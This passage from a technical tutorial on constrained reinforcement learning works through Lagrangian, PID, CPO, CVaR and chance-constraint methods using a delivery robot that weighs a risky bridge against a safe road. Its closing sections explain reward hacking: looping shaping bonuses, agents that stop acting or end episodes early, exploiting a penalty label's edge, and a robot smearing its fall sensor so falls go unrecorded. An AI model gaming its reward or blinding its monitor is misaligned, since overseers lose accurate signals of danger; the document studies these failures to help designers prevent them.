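Suppose for now that the step size $\eta$ is 100,000 and the algorithm measures the cost exactly. At $\lambda = 0$, the bridge is worth 9.99 and the robot always crosses. Its cost of 0.001 exceeds the limit by 0.0009, so the multiplier rises by 90 per round. After 23 rounds it reaches 2,070. The bridge is then worth $9.99 - 2.07 = 7.92$, and the robot switches to the road. With no falls, the multiplier drops by 10 per round. Nine rounds later it is 1,980, the bridge is worth 8.01, and the robot crosses for one round, which raises the multiplier back to 2,070.

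The robot thus uses the bridge in one round out of ten, and its average policy over many rounds is the constrained solution. But each round's policy is either "always cross" or "never cross", so a designer who stops training gets one or the other. She can instead deploy a random mixture of the two. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds such mixtures from the policies found just above and just below the right multiplier.

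### Deciding a dangerous crossing by lot

The optimal robot decides at random at the depot, with a 10% chance of crossing the bridge. For the fleet as a whole, this is reasonable. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day sends 100 over the bridge and loses one robot every ten days on average, the rate the designer accepted. It earns about 2.5% more than it would if every trip used the road.

Each bridge crossing still has a failure probability of 0.001, ten times the stated limit. The robot meets the limit on average only because it usually doesn't cross. After an accident, the operator would have to explain that nothing about that trip gave the robot a reason to take the bridge. If the designer meant that no trip should carry a risk above one in 10,000, she chose the wrong constraint, and the robot should always take the road for a reward of 8.

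When trips differ, the robot can use the same allowance better than by lottery. It could cross on the tenth of trips with the most urgent parcels and earn more, or, if wind causes the falls, cross only in calm weather and fall less often. The lottery is optimal in this example only because the robot cannot tell one trip from another.

### Why the multiplier lags behind a rare cost

Real algorithms estimate the cost from a batch of episodes. If the robot makes 100 trips per round with the same step size, each fall raises the multiplier by 1,000, and each round lowers it by 10 until it reaches zero.

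A robot that always crosses gets through 90% of its rounds without a fall. The multiplier stays at zero until the first fall, which comes after about 1,000 crossings. It usually takes three falls to push the multiplier past 1,990, and by then it is near 2,800. The robot then takes the road for about 8,000 trips while the multiplier slowly decreases, returns to the bridge, and keeps crossing until it falls again. In the long run it falls once per 10,000 trips, because 100 rounds lower the multiplier by as much as one fall raises it. The algorithm meets the limit by alternating between long periods when the robot is too cautious and shorter ones when it takes ten times the permitted risk.

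A smaller step size makes the multiplier change more smoothly but more slowly. With a step of 10,000, the robot falls about 22 times before it first prefers the road. Larger batches give better estimates, but a batch of 100,000 crossings loses about 100 robots. In a simulator, the designer can avoid this trade-off by making falls common and weighting them, as described earlier.

### Updating the multiplier faster

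Some of the oscillation would remain even with perfect measurements. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains it with control theory, the study of devices such as thermostats. The ordinary update adds up all past violations, a method called integral control. The sum grows for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. In one of the paper's tests, on a simulated robot with a cost limit of 200 per episode, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

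Their remedy adds two terms. If $\Delta_k$ is the measured violation in round $k$, a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) multiplier has the form

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big\{0,\ K_I\sum_{j\le k}\Delta_j + K_P\,\Delta_k + K_D\,(\Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1})\Big\}.$$

The proportional term responds immediately to the current violation and falls to zero when the violation ends. The derivative term responds to the trend in cost, so the multiplier can rise before the cost reaches the limit. In the same test, the PID multiplier damped the oscillations and kept the cost within its limit.

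The extra terms need a cost signal that changes gradually, but with 100 trips per round, the robot's measured cost is nearly always 0 or 0.01. A proportional term with $K_P = 100{,}000$ would add 990 to the multiplier in the round of a fall and subtract 10 in the next, so the added caution would last only one round. Averaging the cost over many rounds removes the jumps but brings back the delay.

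*Reward-constrained policy optimisation*, which Chen Tessler, Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor proposed in 2018, instead changes the multiplier $\lambda$ much more slowly than the policy. The agent trains on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The difference in speed lets Tessler and colleagues prove convergence under certain assumptions, but as Stooke and colleagues point out, it also means that the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

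### Limiting each policy update

Joshua Achiam and colleagues took a different route in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Their algorithm, CPO, checks the limit at every update instead of waiting for a multiplier to settle. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for a nearby policy $\pi$ with a higher reward whose predicted cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d.$$

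The cost advantage $A_C$ is how much more cost an action leads to than the current policy's average. The prediction holds only for small changes to the policy, so CPO also limits their size.

With exact values, this works well on the bridge. If the robot crosses on 5% of trips, its cost is 0.00005, and the cost advantage is 0.00095 for the bridge and −0.00005 for the road. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ drops out because the task has a single decision. The predicted cost of crossing on a fraction $b$ of trips is $0.001b$, and CPO stops raising $b$ at 10%.

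With estimated values, CPO fails in the usual way. A batch of 1,000 trips contains 50 crossings, and with 95% probability none of them ends in a fall. CPO then estimates a cost of zero and a cost advantage of zero for both routes, so the constraint allows any number of crossings. If the batch does contain a fall, the estimated cost is at least ten times the limit, and CPO reduces crossings even though the robot was within the limit.

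### From Safety Gym to current methods

Researchers at OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and its simulated robot tasks became the standard benchmark for these algorithms. Each contact with a hazard adds to the cost. Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in the benchmark's original comparison. Their PID multiplier set a new best result in 2020. Costs in these tasks are frequent, so the rankings are weak evidence of how well the algorithms prevent accidents as rare as the robot's.

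Oscillation was still an open problem in 2026. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a widely recognised challenge for methods with a single multiplier, and finds that it gets worse when a neural network assigns a different multiplier to each state. Such a network can also penalise safe states because they are near a hazard. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances, and shows that the PID and ordinary updates are special cases of this controller.

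Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that the exact best multiplier for a fixed policy jumps. It is zero if the cost is below the limit and as large as the designer allows if the cost is above. They replace the jump with a continuous response, which solves

$$\lambda = \beta\,\big[c + m(\lambda) - d\big]$$

within a permitted range. Here $c$ is the policy's average cost, $m(\lambda)$ is a second average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Because the formula adds two averages, the penalty can start before the policy reaches the limit. If the weights in $m$ are nearly equal, the robot's multiplier begins to rise when it crosses on 5% of trips instead of 10%.

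Yu and colleagues tested the method on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents have a first-person view. In six of 18 settings, one version earned more reward than the human baseline while keeping its average cost within the limit, and in four of those six its cost was also lower than the humans'. The formula is smooth, but its output still jumps when the estimate it uses jumps. If the weights are nearly equal, $\beta$ has to be about 19.9 million for the robot's multiplier to settle at 1,990. On a batch of 100 trips, the formula then gives 0 if the robot has not fallen and at least 197,000 if it has fallen once, unless the designer sets a lower maximum.

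In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) use a fixed factor $\eta$ instead of a changing multiplier. They multiply $\eta$ by a function of the violation $x$ that equals $x$ above the limit and levels off smoothly below it, so the agent gets a small bonus for staying well within the limit. According to their theorem, the method preserves the constrained solution if $\eta$ is at least as large as the right multiplier, so the designer must again know that this is 1,990 or guess higher. In the bridge example, the theorem does not hold as stated. The robot's violations lie between −0.0001 and 0.0009, where the function is almost a straight line. With $\eta = 2{,}000$, the method therefore acts like an ordinary penalty of 2,000 and the robot never crosses, which may be acceptable to a designer worried about falls.

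All these methods aim to be safe by the end of training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also requires the policy in every training episode to meet the limit. The agent samples several possible models of its environment and accepts only policies that satisfy the constraint in all of them. If the robot's sampled models had the bridge failing between once and five times in 1,000 crossings, it could cross on at most 2% of trips. This share would grow as experience ruled out the higher failure rates. The method needs at least one policy that is known to be safe from the start. Its guarantee also assumes that the environment changes smoothly with the agent's actions, apart from random noise that follows a bell curve. A bridge deck that suddenly gives way violates this assumption.

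### What an average can hide

Suppose the designer uses a single cost for all damage, with 1 for scraping a kerb and 100 for a fall, and limits the average cost per trip to 0.25. A robot that always takes the road and scrapes a kerb on three trips in ten has an average cost of 0.3, which breaks the limit. A robot that always crosses the river, never scrapes a kerb, and falls in on one trip in a thousand has an average cost of 0.1. The constraint therefore rejects the first robot and accepts the second, even though only the second ever falls into the river. Separate costs with separate limits would prevent this, and a constrained MDP can have any number of them.

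The same problem occurs when one kind of cost is spread unevenly across episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a policy that costs 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25. Multiplier updates use only the average, so they are the same for this policy as for one that costs 10 in every episode.

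Tetteh and Fleming measured how often this happens in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They trained five standard algorithms with a limit of 25 and ran each final policy for 100 episodes. The table shows the results, averaged over three or four training runs, for a task in which a simple robot must reach a goal among hazards.

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
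|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with multiplier | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO with multiplier | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO kept its average cost within the limit, and it barely performed the task. The cost in its worst tenth of episodes was still more than five times the limit. On two harder tasks, worst-tenth costs reached 455. The other four algorithms exceeded the limit even on average, so most of these policies are examples of plain violation, not of danger hidden by an acceptable average. Tetteh and Fleming also ran each policy with its average action instead of sampling actions, which may have changed its cost.

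Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the worst tenth within the limit using four kinds of stricter constraint. In the navigation task, none of 17 settings succeeded. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130. Simulated running robots with a speed limit were much easier to control, and several methods, including ordinary multipliers with a lower internal limit, made the worst tenth safe without giving up the return. They suggest that the worst outcomes can be controlled when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can do this by slowing down slightly, but a robot whose goal lies among hazards may be unable to.

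### Limiting the probability of a violation

A chance constraint restricts how often an episode's cost exceeds the limit, instead of how much cost episodes accumulate. If the designer allowed only 5% of episodes to exceed the limit, the constraint would rule out the policy with ten high-cost episodes in 100. A joint chance constraint bounds the risk over the whole episode. Bounding it separately at each step is weaker, since a risk of 0.0001 at each of 100 steps can add up to nearly 1%.

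For the robot, the chance constraint changes nothing, because its average cost is already its failure probability.

Schmid and colleagues found a different fault in joint chance constraints. Their simulated delivery robot had to reach a target with a probability of at least 60% while using as little energy as possible. A failed trip used almost no energy, and the constraint allowed 40% of trips to fail. The standard solution therefore often made the robot fail by barely moving from the start, and had it take a long, safe route on the other trips. Similarly, a reward of −1 at every step gives an agent an incentive to fall early.

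One proposed method counts energy only on successful trips. With that rule alone, the robot could lower its energy total by crashing whenever a trip used too much energy. The method therefore also excludes successful trips above a certain energy use from both the energy total and the success count, so the robot gains nothing by crashing on them. To apply this rule, the robot must track the energy it has used so far. In a map with a narrow gap between obstacles, the standard robot used 16.23 units of energy on successful trips and 0.68 on failed ones. The robot with the new method used 14.31 and 6.75, because it went through the gap and failed only when it hit something.

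Both numbers come from a method that solves the problem on a grid. A reinforcement learning version did not find the gap and used 16.30 units on successful trips. It updated its multiplier using batches of 1,000 simulated trips. That is enough to measure a success rate of 60%, but too few to check a limit of one failure in 10,000, because a robot exactly at that limit would complete 1,000 trips without a failure 90% of the time.

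### Scoring only the worst trips

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, for a chosen $\alpha$. Tetteh and Fleming's worst-tenth cost is a CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$. An agent can also maximise the CVaR of its return, so that only its worst trips affect the objective.

Suppose a fall has a value of −100. The average return of the bridge is $0.999 \times 10 - 0.001 \times 100 = 9.89$. The worst 10% of crossings consist of the falls, which make up 0.1% of all crossings, and safe crossings for the other 9.9%. Their average is

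$$\frac{0.001 \times (-100) + 0.099 \times 10}{0.1} = 8.9.$$

For the worst 1%, it is $(-0.1 + 0.009 \times 10)/0.01 = -1.0$. The road is worth 8 in every case, so only the last criterion makes the robot avoid the bridge.

In general, if a fall has a value of $-C$ and $\alpha$ is at least 0.001, the bridge scores $10 - 0.001(C+10)/\alpha$, and the robot switches to the road when

$$C > \frac{2\alpha}{0.001} - 10.$$

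| Fraction of trips counted | Bridge, with a fall valued at −100 | Penalty needed for the road |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.89 | 1,990 |
| Worst 10% | 8.9 | 190 |
| Worst 1% | −1.0 | 10 |

CVaR therefore reduces the penalty the designer needs, but she then has to choose $\alpha$, which also depends on how rare the fall is. If the bridge failed once in 100,000 crossings, the worst 1% of crossings would average 9.89 and the robot would cross.

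Applying CVaR to the cost helps even less on the bridge than applying it to the return. When the cost is 0 or 1 and the failure probability $p$ is below $\alpha$, the CVaR is $p/\alpha$, so a limit of 0.001 on the worst tenth of episodes is the same constraint as a limit of 0.0001 on the average. A CVaR limit on cost adds to a limit on average cost only when bad episodes vary in cost, as they do in Safety-Gymnasium.

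### Learning the tail of the cost

To estimate CVaR directly, an agent needs many complete episodes. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) instead trains a critic to predict the distribution of the return and calculates CVaR from that prediction. Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Qisong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, does the same for cost. It extends soft actor-critic, a common method that also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. The critic predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of future cost, and a multiplier enforces a limit on

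$$\mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha},$$

which is the CVaR of a normal distribution. Here $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $z_\alpha$ is the point that cuts off a fraction $\alpha$ of it. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that WCSAC and a related method had fewer violations than methods that limit the average.

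WCSAC's formula assumes a normal distribution, which fits the cost of rare falls poorly. The robot's cost on the bridge has a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.032. For the worst 10% of outcomes, the formula gives 0.057, over five times the true value of 0.01, which makes it too cautious. For the worst 0.1%, all of which are falls, it gives 0.11 when the true value is 1, so it greatly underestimates the catastrophe. A later version of WCSAC predicts the quantiles of the cost instead of assuming a normal distribution. This can capture the shape of the distribution, but it still requires examples of falls.

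The multiplier can also depend on the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) updates the multiplier from the CVaR of recent episodes, which signals a violation more strongly than the average does. The method had the lowest cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. However, Tetteh and Fleming note that the tables give average costs, so they do not show whether the tail was within the limit.

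### Why tail objectives waste data

An agent that maximises the worst 1% of its returns discards 99% of its episodes, so the robot would learn from only ten of 1,000 crossings. Focusing on the tail does not make falls more common, and those ten crossings would contain one fall on average. There is a 37% probability that they would contain none, in which case the bridge would get a perfect score of 10.

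Training only on the worst episodes can also hide good behaviour, a problem Ido Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In their Guarded Maze, an agent can take a short path past a guard, who sometimes imposes a heavy cost, or a longer safe path. A standard CVaR method learned to avoid the guard, and by about the 15th batch, up to half of its training episodes reached the goal by the long path. Yet the agent did not learn to prefer that path, because the algorithm learned only from the worst episodes, and in those the agent never reached the goal. A delivery robot trained on the worst tenth of its trips would have the same problem if it still got lost on a fifth of them, because that tenth would include no successful routes to compare.

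Greenberg and colleagues' remedy starts with a large $\alpha$ and gradually reduces it, so that the agent can first learn from its successes. With this change alone, the agent encountered the long path but also became less averse to risk, and it went back to the short one. So they combine the gradual reduction with a form of the importance sampling described earlier, which generates difficult conditions more often. This sampling requires some control over those conditions, which a designer has in a simulator but not on a real river.

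### Limiting the worst moment

For some systems, the largest cost at any moment matters more than the total. A bridge that can carry one tonne is in danger from a two-tonne lorry, but not from a hundred bicycles crossing one at a time. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual multiplier method can fail for such peak costs, even when Slater's condition holds.

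Their example has one decision, which the agent may face repeatedly. It can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9 and the expected peak cost must not exceed 0.4. An agent that stops with probability $p$ each time has an expected peak of $(1-p)/2$, so $p$ must be at least 0.2. Its return is then

$$\frac{8 - 4p}{0.1 + 0.9p} = \frac{7.2}{0.28} = 25.7.$$

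The Lagrangian gives 64.8. The published proof has a sign error in the Lagrangian, but correcting it doesn't change this number. The difference between 64.8 and the value of the best permitted policy is called a duality gap, and it means that no multiplier leads the agent to that policy.

The gap depends on requiring the agent to draw a new random number at every decision. If it randomizes only once, at the start, and then continues forever with probability 0.8 or stops at once with probability 0.2, its expected peak is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and its return is $0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 4 = 64.8$, which closes the gap. An expected peak is still an average, so it can meet the limit of 0.4 even though the cost reaches 0.5 in 80% of episodes. If the limit applied to the peak in every episode, the agent could never continue.

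Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoid multipliers by training on whichever is currently larger, the violation or the task objective divided by a scaling factor. They prove that the violation is at most $\epsilon$ if the scaling factor is at least $1/((1-\gamma)\epsilon)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 0.0001, the factor is a million, so the task objective has very little influence until the agent is almost safe. In tests with altered gravity, the method kept a balanced cart and a running robot below their peak limits. The cart's limit was on its distance from the centre, which gives plenty of warning before a violation.

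### Certificates for reaching the goal safely

An agent that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state has a reach-avoid task. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use a certificate for such tasks, a function $v(s)$ that is never larger than the true probability of success from $s$. One such function is 1 at the goal, 0 in unsafe states, and elsewhere

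$$v(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big].$$

If the certificate at the start is at least 0.9999, the policy meets a limit of one failure in 10,000.

Discounting makes the certificate too low to be useful here. Suppose the bridge takes three moves, the road takes ten, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The certificate is $0.999 \times 0.99^3 = 0.969$ for the bridge and $0.99^{10} = 0.904$ for the road, which never fails. The safer route has the lower certificate, and both are far below 0.9999. The road would pass only if $\gamma$ were above 0.99999.

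Pan and colleagues address this problem by dividing by the average discount on successful trips. This restores the right scale, but it relies on an approximation, so the result only estimates the success probability and is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. They also replace the 0-or-1 values with graded ones, so that the agent gets feedback before it reaches the goal. In simulated robot tasks with random disturbances, their method had lower costs and succeeded more reliably than earlier methods.

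### Whether a reward could do the same

A constraint can rank policies in a way that no single reward can, even though a multiplier is only a penalty that training adjusts. When comparing two policies, the constrained objective in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) ranks the one with the higher return first if both meet the limit, but if at least one breaks it, the safer policy ranks first. The paper proves that no reward that depends only on the current state and action produces this ranking, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

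In the bridge example, the robot's expected return under any such reward is a linear function of $b$, the fraction of trips on which it crosses. The return is therefore either constant or highest at $b = 0$ or $b = 1$. The constrained objective rises until $b = 0.1$ and then falls, so no penalty can reproduce it.

The result is limited in two ways. First, it concerns the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate show that a suitable reward can still make any single policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, as "always take the road" does. For the robot, the only policy that a penalty cannot single out is the lottery, which many designers would not want. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to match because training in complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must compare imperfect ones correctly. Second, the proof keeps the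 states fixed. A designer can express more with a reward by adding memory to the state, as Schmid and colleagues do with the energy used so far.

A constraint is useful in practice because its limit keeps the same meaning when the task changes. Suppose the company doubles the reward for a fast delivery to 20. With a fixed penalty of 10,000, the bridge is now worth $19.98 - 10 = 9.98$, and a robot that used to take the road starts crossing on every trip. A multiplier would rise to about 11,980 and bring the failure probability back to one in 10,000, without the designer having to notice that the old penalty had become too small.

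This advantage shrinks as the limit approaches zero. If the designer permits no falls, no policy can have a cost strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails. The multiplier also can never decrease, because the cost is never less than $d = 0$. With 100 trips per round and a step size of 100,000, each fall adds 1,000 to the multiplier, and after two falls the robot always takes the road. The designer could avoid losing those two robots by starting the multiplier at 10,000, but she would then be choosing a penalty by hand.

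## How agents game shaped safety signals

A multiplier can keep the delivery robot's recorded falls within a limit, but it does nothing about falls that the cost signal misses. Every penalty, bonus and warning score has this weakness, because each measures something that is usually correlated with danger. A robot trained to increase its reward may learn behaviour for which that measurement no longer reflects the danger.

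### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, the true one and the proxy that the agent trains on. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true return of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy return. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

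Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The definition requires a numerical true objective, so suppose the designer would value a fall at −10,000. Suppose also that the robot can stay at the depot for a reward of 0.

| Policy | Task reward | Reward with a penalty of 20,000 | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 8 | 8 | 8 |
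| Bridge | 9.99 | −10.01 | −0.01 |
| Road or bridge, at random | 8.995 | −1.005 | 3.995 |

The task reward is hackable because it wrongly ranks the bridge above the road. The penalty of 20,000 is twice what the designer would choose, but the penalised reward still ranks the first three policies correctly, so it is unhackable among those three. Adding the fourth policy, the random mixture, makes it hackable, because it ranks the mixture below staying at the depot while the true objective ranks it above.

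Skalse and colleagues prove that proxy rewards are nearly always hackable when the agent can vary its action probabilities freely. In that case, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not change this result. But if the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

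They call their own definition arguably too strict, and add that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A robot trained with the penalty of 20,000 would settle on the road, which is also the best policy for the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that allows for this. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulator, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which calls this definition less strict, writes the condition for a hackable proxy as

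$$J_1(\pi^*_{2}) < J_1(\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\pi^*_2$ is the best policy for the proxy. Suppose the company's old robots took the road on nine trips in ten and stayed at the depot on the tenth, for a true value of 7.2. On everything those robots did, the task reward and the true objective agree perfectly. The best policy for the task reward is still the bridge, at −0.01, so the task reward is hackable. The reward with the penalty of 20,000 leads to the road, at 8, and passes.

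### Two failures that look like gaming

A robot with a penalty of 500 for falling crosses the bridge every time, because crossing is still worth 9.49. That reward is also hackable by the formal definition. But the signal records every fall and the robot is penalized for each one, so a penalty above 1,990 solves the problem. The diver in Seaquest who kept dying for more points may have been a similar case. A larger penalty doesn't stop gaming in the narrower sense, because the agent has found a way to avoid incurring it.

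The other case that can be mistaken for gaming is a policy that has not finished learning. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 and the robot still crosses because it has never fallen. Its expected training reward is −0.01, compared with 8 for taking the road, so it is doing badly on both the given reward and the true objective. More training or better sampling should fix this. Until the first fall, though, its average score per trip is 10, so its records look the same as those of a robot that games the signal.

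### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to a passage from the paper that Klassen quotes, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

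Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each metre it moves closer to a distant goal. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it moves about 40 metres closer and about 40 metres farther away on every lap. Without a penalty for moving away, each lap adds about 40 to its total reward, and the agent can ride any number of laps.

Klassen gives a smaller version in which the agent receives a reward of -1 for every ordinary move, 100 for reaching the goal, and a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. One move forward and one back then give a total reward of $2 - 1 = 1$. With no discounting and no time limit, the agent gets more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If each backward move also carries a penalty of 3, the total for the same two moves is $2 - 4 = -2$.

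*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts a documented case similar to Murphy's soccer example. A robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

### The loop test

These cases suggest a test that a designer can apply before training. The designer adds up the shaping rewards along any sequence of moves that ends in the state where it began. If the total is positive, the agent may be able to accumulate reward by repeating the sequence. The bonus of 1 for approaching the bridge and backing away, described at the start, fails this test.

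A bonus for progress alone always fails. Khabibullaev and Dandekar write it as $\max(0, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s))$, where $\Phi$ is a score for closeness to the goal. Around a closed loop, the rises in $\Phi$ must equal the falls, and the bonus pays for the rises only. The total is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t |\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)|,$$

which is positive on every loop where the score changes at all.

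Potential-based shaping without discounting adds up to exactly zero on every loop, and *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves that no other kind of reward does. The paper concerns agents that work through long visual tasks, and its shaping reward $F(x,y)$ depends on how much evidence the agent has verified before and after a step. Suppose every loop adds up to zero. The loop that stays at 0 gives $F(0,0) = 0$. Now define $h(x) = F(0,x)$. The loop from 0 to $x$ and back gives $F(x,0) = -h(x)$, and the loop from 0 to $x$ to $y$ and back gives

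$$h(x) + F(x,y) - h(y) = 0.$$

So $F(x,y) = h(y) - h(x)$, which is a difference of potentials.

A common mistake is to reward the agent for its current score at every step instead of for the change in that score. The agent can then keep collecting reward without making progress. Suppose an episode has 20 steps and the final answer makes up 0.2 of the score. Under the formula in *ViStep-RL*, an agent that verifies everything else in the first step and never answers collects $20 \times 0.8 = 16$, while an agent that progresses steadily and answers at the end collects only 10.5.

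With discounting, the test should compare whole episodes with and without the loop, because the loop's shaping reward alone can be misleading. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a loop of six moves from a state with a potential of −1 earns $(0.99^6 - 1) \times (-1) = 0.06$. But the loop also delays the rest of the shaping reward, which totals 1 from that state. The delay reduces that total to 0.94, which exactly cancels the loop's gain.

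The task reward can also keep a loop from producing a net gain. If the bonus in Klassen's example were 1.5 instead of 3, going forward and back would lose 0.5 overall. A signal that passes the test can still change the best policy, as the unrefunded penalty at the edge of the bridge does. The test finds only exploits that the agent can repeat, but most ways of gaming a safety signal require no repetition.

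### Refusing to act

If a danger detector subtracts 0.5 from the robot's reward for each step near water, and the road runs beside the river for 20 steps, the total reward for taking the road is $8 - 10 = -2$. The robot therefore stays at the depot, where it has no safety violations but makes no deliveries.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested shaping rewards that penalised an agent for moving closer to a violation of its safety rule, in a grid world with coloured zones and bombs. For a Q-learner that had a penalty instead of a shield, this shaping made learning unstable, and the policy collapsed to the safest possible one, which earned no reward. With the shield, the same shaping made learning slightly unstable and led to a suboptimal policy. A second kind of shaping, based on cycles in the automaton, improved both safety and reward for the unshielded learner. If the first kind was correctly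 potential-based, it did not change which policy was optimal. The zero-reward policy would then have been optimal only if the penalty already made it so, and the collapse may have been a failure to learn.

Even a correct potential can, in the short run, reward an agent for standing still. In the lava grids of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the potential is −1 at the start and $\gamma = 0.99$, so an agent that stays at the start receives 0.01 per step. Over a full episode of 324 steps, this totals 3.24 before discounting, compared with about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. The discounted return is still higher for reaching the goal, but a learner that rescales its rewards as it trains may react to the undiscounted amounts. Some agents got stuck in loops in the version with a wall. Shifting the potential so that standing still carried a small penalty did not free them, so the bonus alone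 cannot explain the failure.

### Ending the episode early

Suppose the robot is on a one-way path along the river, with a charge of 1 for each of the 30 steps ahead. Finishing the trip brings $8 - 30 = -22$. If the penalty for a fall is 10, driving into the river at once brings only −10, so the warning signal meant to keep the robot out of the water makes falling in the better option. To prevent this, the penalty for a fall must exceed 22, the net loss from finishing the trip.

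The simulated delivery robot of Schmid and colleagues had the same kind of incentive, since it saved energy by failing near its starting point. Potential-based shaping can create such an incentive temporarily, through the refund described earlier for stepping into lava. The incentive on the river path is lasting because the plunge is the best policy for that reward.

### Staying outside the label, and harm it leaves out

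An agent can avoid a shaped penalty by staying just outside the area labelled dangerous, even if the risk there is still too high. Suppose the designer labels everything within 1 metre of the water as dangerous and replaces the penalty of 10,000 for falling in with a penalty of 5 for entering that strip. A track along the bank is shorter than the road and gives a reward of 8.5 before any penalty. The robot receives 3.5 if it drives 0.9 metres from the water, but the full 8.5 at 1.1 metres. If it still slides in once in 10,000 trips at 1.1 metres, the track's true value is about $8.5 - 1 = 7.5$, which is less than the road's 8, but the robot takes the track every time. Keeping the penalty for the fall itself would correct this, although the robot would again have to learn from a very rare event.

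Other harms have no label. Suppose the robot can halve its risk of falling by keeping close to the inside railing, where it knocks down a pedestrian once in 200 crossings. The cost signal counts only falls. Under the limit of one fall in 10,000 trips, the robot can now cross on 20% of trips instead of 10%, which raises its average reward from 8.199 to about 8.40. It also knocks down a pedestrian once in 1,000 trips. Recorded safety and reward are both at least as good as before.

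Skalse and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a robot that cleans a house. The owner values each of three clean rooms at 1, but the reward counts only the attic. It therefore ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer to have those two rooms clean. They also cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on rewards that omit some of what matters. Optimising such a reward can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad if each good thing has diminishing returns and improving one comes increasingly at the expense of others.

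A learned detector leaves things out in less predictable places, as the classifier in the Road Runner experiment did.

### Acting on the sensor

Suppose a water sensor under the robot detects falls, and the robot can smear it with mud for a reward of −0.1. The smeared sensor never registers a fall, so the robot's expected reward for crossing the bridge is $9.99 - 0.1 = 9.89$, whatever the penalty for falling. The true value, which includes that penalty, is −0.11. Raising the penalty from 10,000 to a million would make crossing with a clean sensor far worse but wouldn't change the expected reward for crossing with a smeared one.

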